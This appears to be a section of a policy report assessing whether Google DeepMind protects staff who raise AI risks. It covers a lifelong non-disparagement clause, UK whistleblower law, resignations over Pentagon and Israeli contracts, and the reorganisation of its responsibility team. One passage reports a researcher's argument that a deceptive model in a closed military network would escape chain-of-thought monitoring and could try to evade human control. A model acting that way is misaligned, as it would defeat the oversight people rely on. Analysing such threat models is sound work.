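The Washington Post reported on 3 November 2026 that some contracts at Google DeepMind in Britain contain a non-disparagement clause that bars staff for life from publicly criticising the company. The dispute over the clause shows how free some DeepMind staff feel to speak. But the dispute is about public criticism, whereas indicator 7 of Measure 8.3 covers retaliation against people who take information about systemic risk to an authority.

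### The lifelong non-disparagement clause

The dispute grew out of the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who left DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's military work. She told the BBC that her contract in principle banned her for life from criticising Google and that she had decided to ignore it, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). On 21 October Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, posted that their contracts made staff scared to speak out about AI safety and military uses. His post appears in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026).

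Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion, where some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. An anonymous employee told the Post that people often learn about the harms of AI only because staff speak out (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

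Google made two concessions. An executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticise the company after leaving. *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026) dates this message to the week of the Post's report. Google also dropped the post-employment part of the ban from new hires' contracts. A spokesperson told the Post only that this change was recent, so it may have come before the protest.

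The spokesperson also pointed to Google's internal channels for safety concerns. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the statement: "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility."

Contracts that staff had already signed stayed as they were, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). That left three groups in different positions:

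- Former staff with the clause in their contracts have Google's word that it will not enforce it.
- Current staff with the clause may not criticise Google publicly while they work there, and would have to rely on the same promise after leaving.
- New hires may criticise Google once they leave. They still seem to face a ban while employed, since Google removed only the part that extended it.

Staff want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts too. There was no sign of a further concession by 9 November, when Ette Media described continuing unease. Google has not disclosed how many people the clause binds. The Post examined one contract and interviewed two employees, which is too little evidence to show whether the clause is standard, fairly rare or somewhere in between.

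The press accounts are consistent with Google's late 2025 survey answer that clauses of this kind limit only public disclosure. They are harder to reconcile with its claim to protect disclosures to journalists in serious cases. If its policy does override the clause in such cases, the staff who fear they cannot warn the public either don't know about the policy or don't trust it. Google could have sent the yearly notice described in indicator 6 and still left staff unsure whether the policy overrides the clause.

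### What UK law does to the clause

Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract term is void to the extent that it tries to stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure". The worker must disclose information and reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of the wrongs listed in the Act. These include crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, dangers to someone's health or safety, and attempts to conceal any of these.

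The conditions get stricter as the information moves further from the employer:

| Who receives the information | Main further conditions |
|---|---|
| The employer | None |
| A regulator on the UK government's list | The worker reasonably believes that the matter is within the regulator's remit and that the information is substantially true |
| Anyone else, including a journalist | The worker reasonably believes the information, does not act for personal gain and acts reasonably. Normally the worker must also have reported it to the employer or a listed regulator first, or have reason to fear reprisals or a cover-up |

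For exceptionally serious wrongs, the Act drops the requirement that a person must have reported first or fear reprisals. The protection also continues after they leave the job.

Suppose a DeepMind engineer in London reveals test results suggesting that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The results are information about a danger to life, so Google could not lawfully use the clause to silence her if she met the other conditions. If she wrote instead that Google's leaders had abandoned their values, that would be an opinion, and the Act would probably not protect her.

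The AI Office, as an EU body, does not appear to be on the UK government's list of regulators. A London engineer who wrote to it would therefore probably have to meet the same conditions for protection as one who called a newspaper. Indicator 7 does not distinguish between bodies on the list and other recipients.

An unenforceable clause can still deter people, because they have to decide whether to speak before a court has ruled on whether the law protects them. Breese reports that Liguori had always been prepared to lose her job but saw "being sued by Google" as a different kind of risk. Even a former employee who was sure to win might not be able to afford a case against Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, has a market value of around $3.5 trillion.

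The clause could be unenforceable without being meant to "intimidate people", contrary to what one employee told the Post. Lawyers often reuse old contract terms without much thought, and Google's change for new hires suggests that it did not consider the lifelong ban essential. But the effect on staff is much the same whatever the motive. The executive's promise should reassure people who have left, and an English court might well hold Google to it, but a written amendment would save them from having to argue that the promise is binding.

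### Liguori and the Pentagon contract

Liguori worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. During her maternity leave she became increasingly concerned about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021. She returned in August 2025 and wrote to her immediate colleagues urging them to act. She also tried and failed to persuade executives to end Google's role in Israeli military operations. Google says publicly that its work with Israel is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

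Liguori's second reason for resigning was that Google agreed in April 2026 to supply AI to the Pentagon for classified work. More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Google to refuse. About two-fifths of them worked at DeepMind and another two-fifths in the cloud division, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Liguori stopped work the day after Google signed the agreement, using sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. In October she sent colleagues a resignation letter urging them to "stay human".

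While she worked at Google, she criticised it in the press, telling Bloomberg that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders, as reported in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. She kept her job until she chose to leave, and the executive's message in November implies that Google will not sue her. Her case is therefore evidence that Google did not change its mind and that her contract frightened her, but not that Google dismissed her for speaking out.

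Measure 8.3 hardly covers it. Liguori took her objections to colleagues, executives and journalists, and they were mainly about Google's customers.

### Whether military use is a systemic risk

The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Military use is not among them. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public security and fundamental rights, and a critic could argue that AI-driven mass surveillance is one of these.

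The AI Act makes that argument difficult. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it defines systemic risk partly by a model's impact on the EU market. An American military system on a closed network would probably fall under that exclusion and have little impact on that market. Liguori's argument also fits poorly with the chapter's loss-of-control category, because she told Ette Media that the greatest danger may come when the technology works exactly as designed.

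Some objections to the Pentagon contract do concern systemic risk. The 600 signatories pointed out that classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google could not monitor or limit what its models did there. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left over the contract, argues in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that one of the best ways to catch a deceptive model is to read its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. He argues that nobody with the right training would do this by default inside a closed military data centre. A model trying to escape human control there would be weakly supervised and have access to powerful people and infrastructure.

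That is a loss-of-control risk, and reporting it to the AI Office could fall within indicator 7 if Google also sells the model in Europe. The argument is partly guesswork, because Turner infers how Google delivers the model, and the military could train its own monitors. Google's managers told staff that providing access through its standard programming interface, on industry-standard terms, was a responsible way to support national security.

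### What happened when Turner raised concerns internally

Turner's account describes in unusual detail what happened when he raised concerns internally. In February 2026 he emailed the chief executives of Google, DeepMind and Google Cloud about contracts with US immigration authorities, and none of the three replied. He then argued in a staff discussion channel against a military deal without limits, and helped gather about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. He and Dean also both signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in its dispute with the Pentagon.

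In April, Turner sent Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an oversight body. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that an answer would take months. Google signed the Pentagon contract before he got an answer. By Turner's account, the contract permits "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust safety settings at the government's request. It also states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner considers that wording non-binding.

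He describes no reprisals. He was free to challenge a major decision in front of colleagues and to lobby Google's executives, which is the kind of openness indicator 2 describes. But Google does not appear to have evaluated his proposal properly, and indicator 5 is that companies act on what staff report. His case is weak evidence on indicator 5, because much of his proposed policy on government contracts had little to do with systemic risk. He also acknowledges that readers cannot verify his account of private conversations.

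Turner reports one episode in Google's favour. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, though it officially cited a lack of resources. Internal objections can therefore stop a project at Google, at least sometimes.

Two other resignations were more closely related to the subject of the Code. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels left DeepMind in September 2026 after raising concerns about safety and the pace of AI development. Chughtai warned that progress may be moving faster than research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Engels said advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. The warnings were public, so indicator 7 would cover them only on the wide reading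 of "publishing", and only to the extent that they revealed information about Google's own models.

### The responsibility team and the union

In August 2026 Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs department, whose president had announced the signing of the Code. The move raised fears that the team would lose access, independence and the ability to detect threats, according to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a news item from Blueprint for Free Speech, which campaigns for whistleblowers.

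This bears directly on indicator 3, the independence of staff who assess and mitigate systemic risk. One argument for the move is that a team outside DeepMind does not answer to the managers who want to release the next model. Companies in many industries keep risk staff apart from the people they check. But global affairs deals with governments and looks after the company's legal and political interests, so its leaders may have their own reasons to prefer reassuring findings. The team could also hear about problems later because it is further from the engineers.

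The timing gives the critics some support. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Google changed its AI leadership the same month and stressed the need to move faster. Some DeepMind employees saw the changes as a further weakening of a unit that had once been independent. The most important question for Measure 8.3 is whether the 90 people can still test models before release and take bad results to someone with the power to delay a release, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

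Staff have also sought more influence through a union. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union said that 98% of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed a bid for recognition, according to Fortune (2026). The campaign aims to stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using Google's AI. Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* reported that Google confirmed receiving the unions' request but said no formal vote on unionising had taken place. Both statements can be true, because a union's poll of its own members is not a statutory ballot of the whole workforce.

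Union recognition would have a limited effect on whistleblowing. If a union wins it through the statutory procedure, the employer normally has to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could also agree to discuss reporting channels or the non-disparagement clause, and a union could support members who feared a lawsuit.

### Earlier disputes

Much of Google's reputation on retaliation comes from events before the Code existed. In November 2020 a manager demanded that Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, retract a paper criticising a technology behind some of Google's search results. Gebru left in early December. She said she was fired, while Google said it had accepted her resignation (Fortune, April 2021).

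Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader and a co-author of the paper, publicly criticised how Google had treated Gebru. In January 2021 Google locked her out of its network. The company told Fortune (2021) that an account had copied thousands of files and shared them with outsiders. Google fired her in February. The dispute was about research on the harms of language models, so it is relevant to whether staff can challenge decisions. But neither woman's case was about a report to a regulator, and both happened more than four years before Google signed the code.

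The dismissals over Project Nimbus in April 2024 have less to do with AI risk. Employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, and Google fired 28 people and later others, for a total of about 50 according to the campaign group behind the protests. Google said that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity inside its buildings, while the group said that some had only watched. If the group is right, the dismissals count against Google as an employer, but they still would not show how it treats an engineer who reports a dangerous model.

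In June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws are inadequate because those laws focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to rule out non-disparagement agreements that cover concerns about risk and to create an anonymous reporting process, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Indicator 7 partly answers the complaint about illegality, because it covers dangers that break no rule. The Code does not mention non-disparagement agreements, and more than two years after the letter DeepMind staff in Britain were still finding them in their contracts.

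### Retaliation for reports to an authority

There appear to have been no public reports since August 2025 of Google punishing someone for giving an authority information about systemic risk. Such a case would be the most direct evidence against Google under indicator 7.

The absence of retaliation would count strongly in Google's favour only if staff had reported concerns to the AI Office and kept their jobs and career prospects. There may have been no such reports, and nobody outside the AI Office and Google is likely to know. The AI Office's reporting tool opened only in November 2025, and cautious staff had a reason to wait until the Whistleblower Directive covered the AI Act in August 2026.

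Retaliation could also have happened without becoming public. Poor performance reviews and stalled promotions rarely make the news. Employment claims can take a year or more to reach a hearing, and many end in confidential settlements. But DeepMind's staff have been talking to journalists throughout 2026 about contracts, military work and safety, so a blatant dismissal for writing to a regulator would have had a fair chance of coming out. The lack of public reports is therefore slight evidence against the crudest forms of retaliation, but almost no evidence against milder ones.
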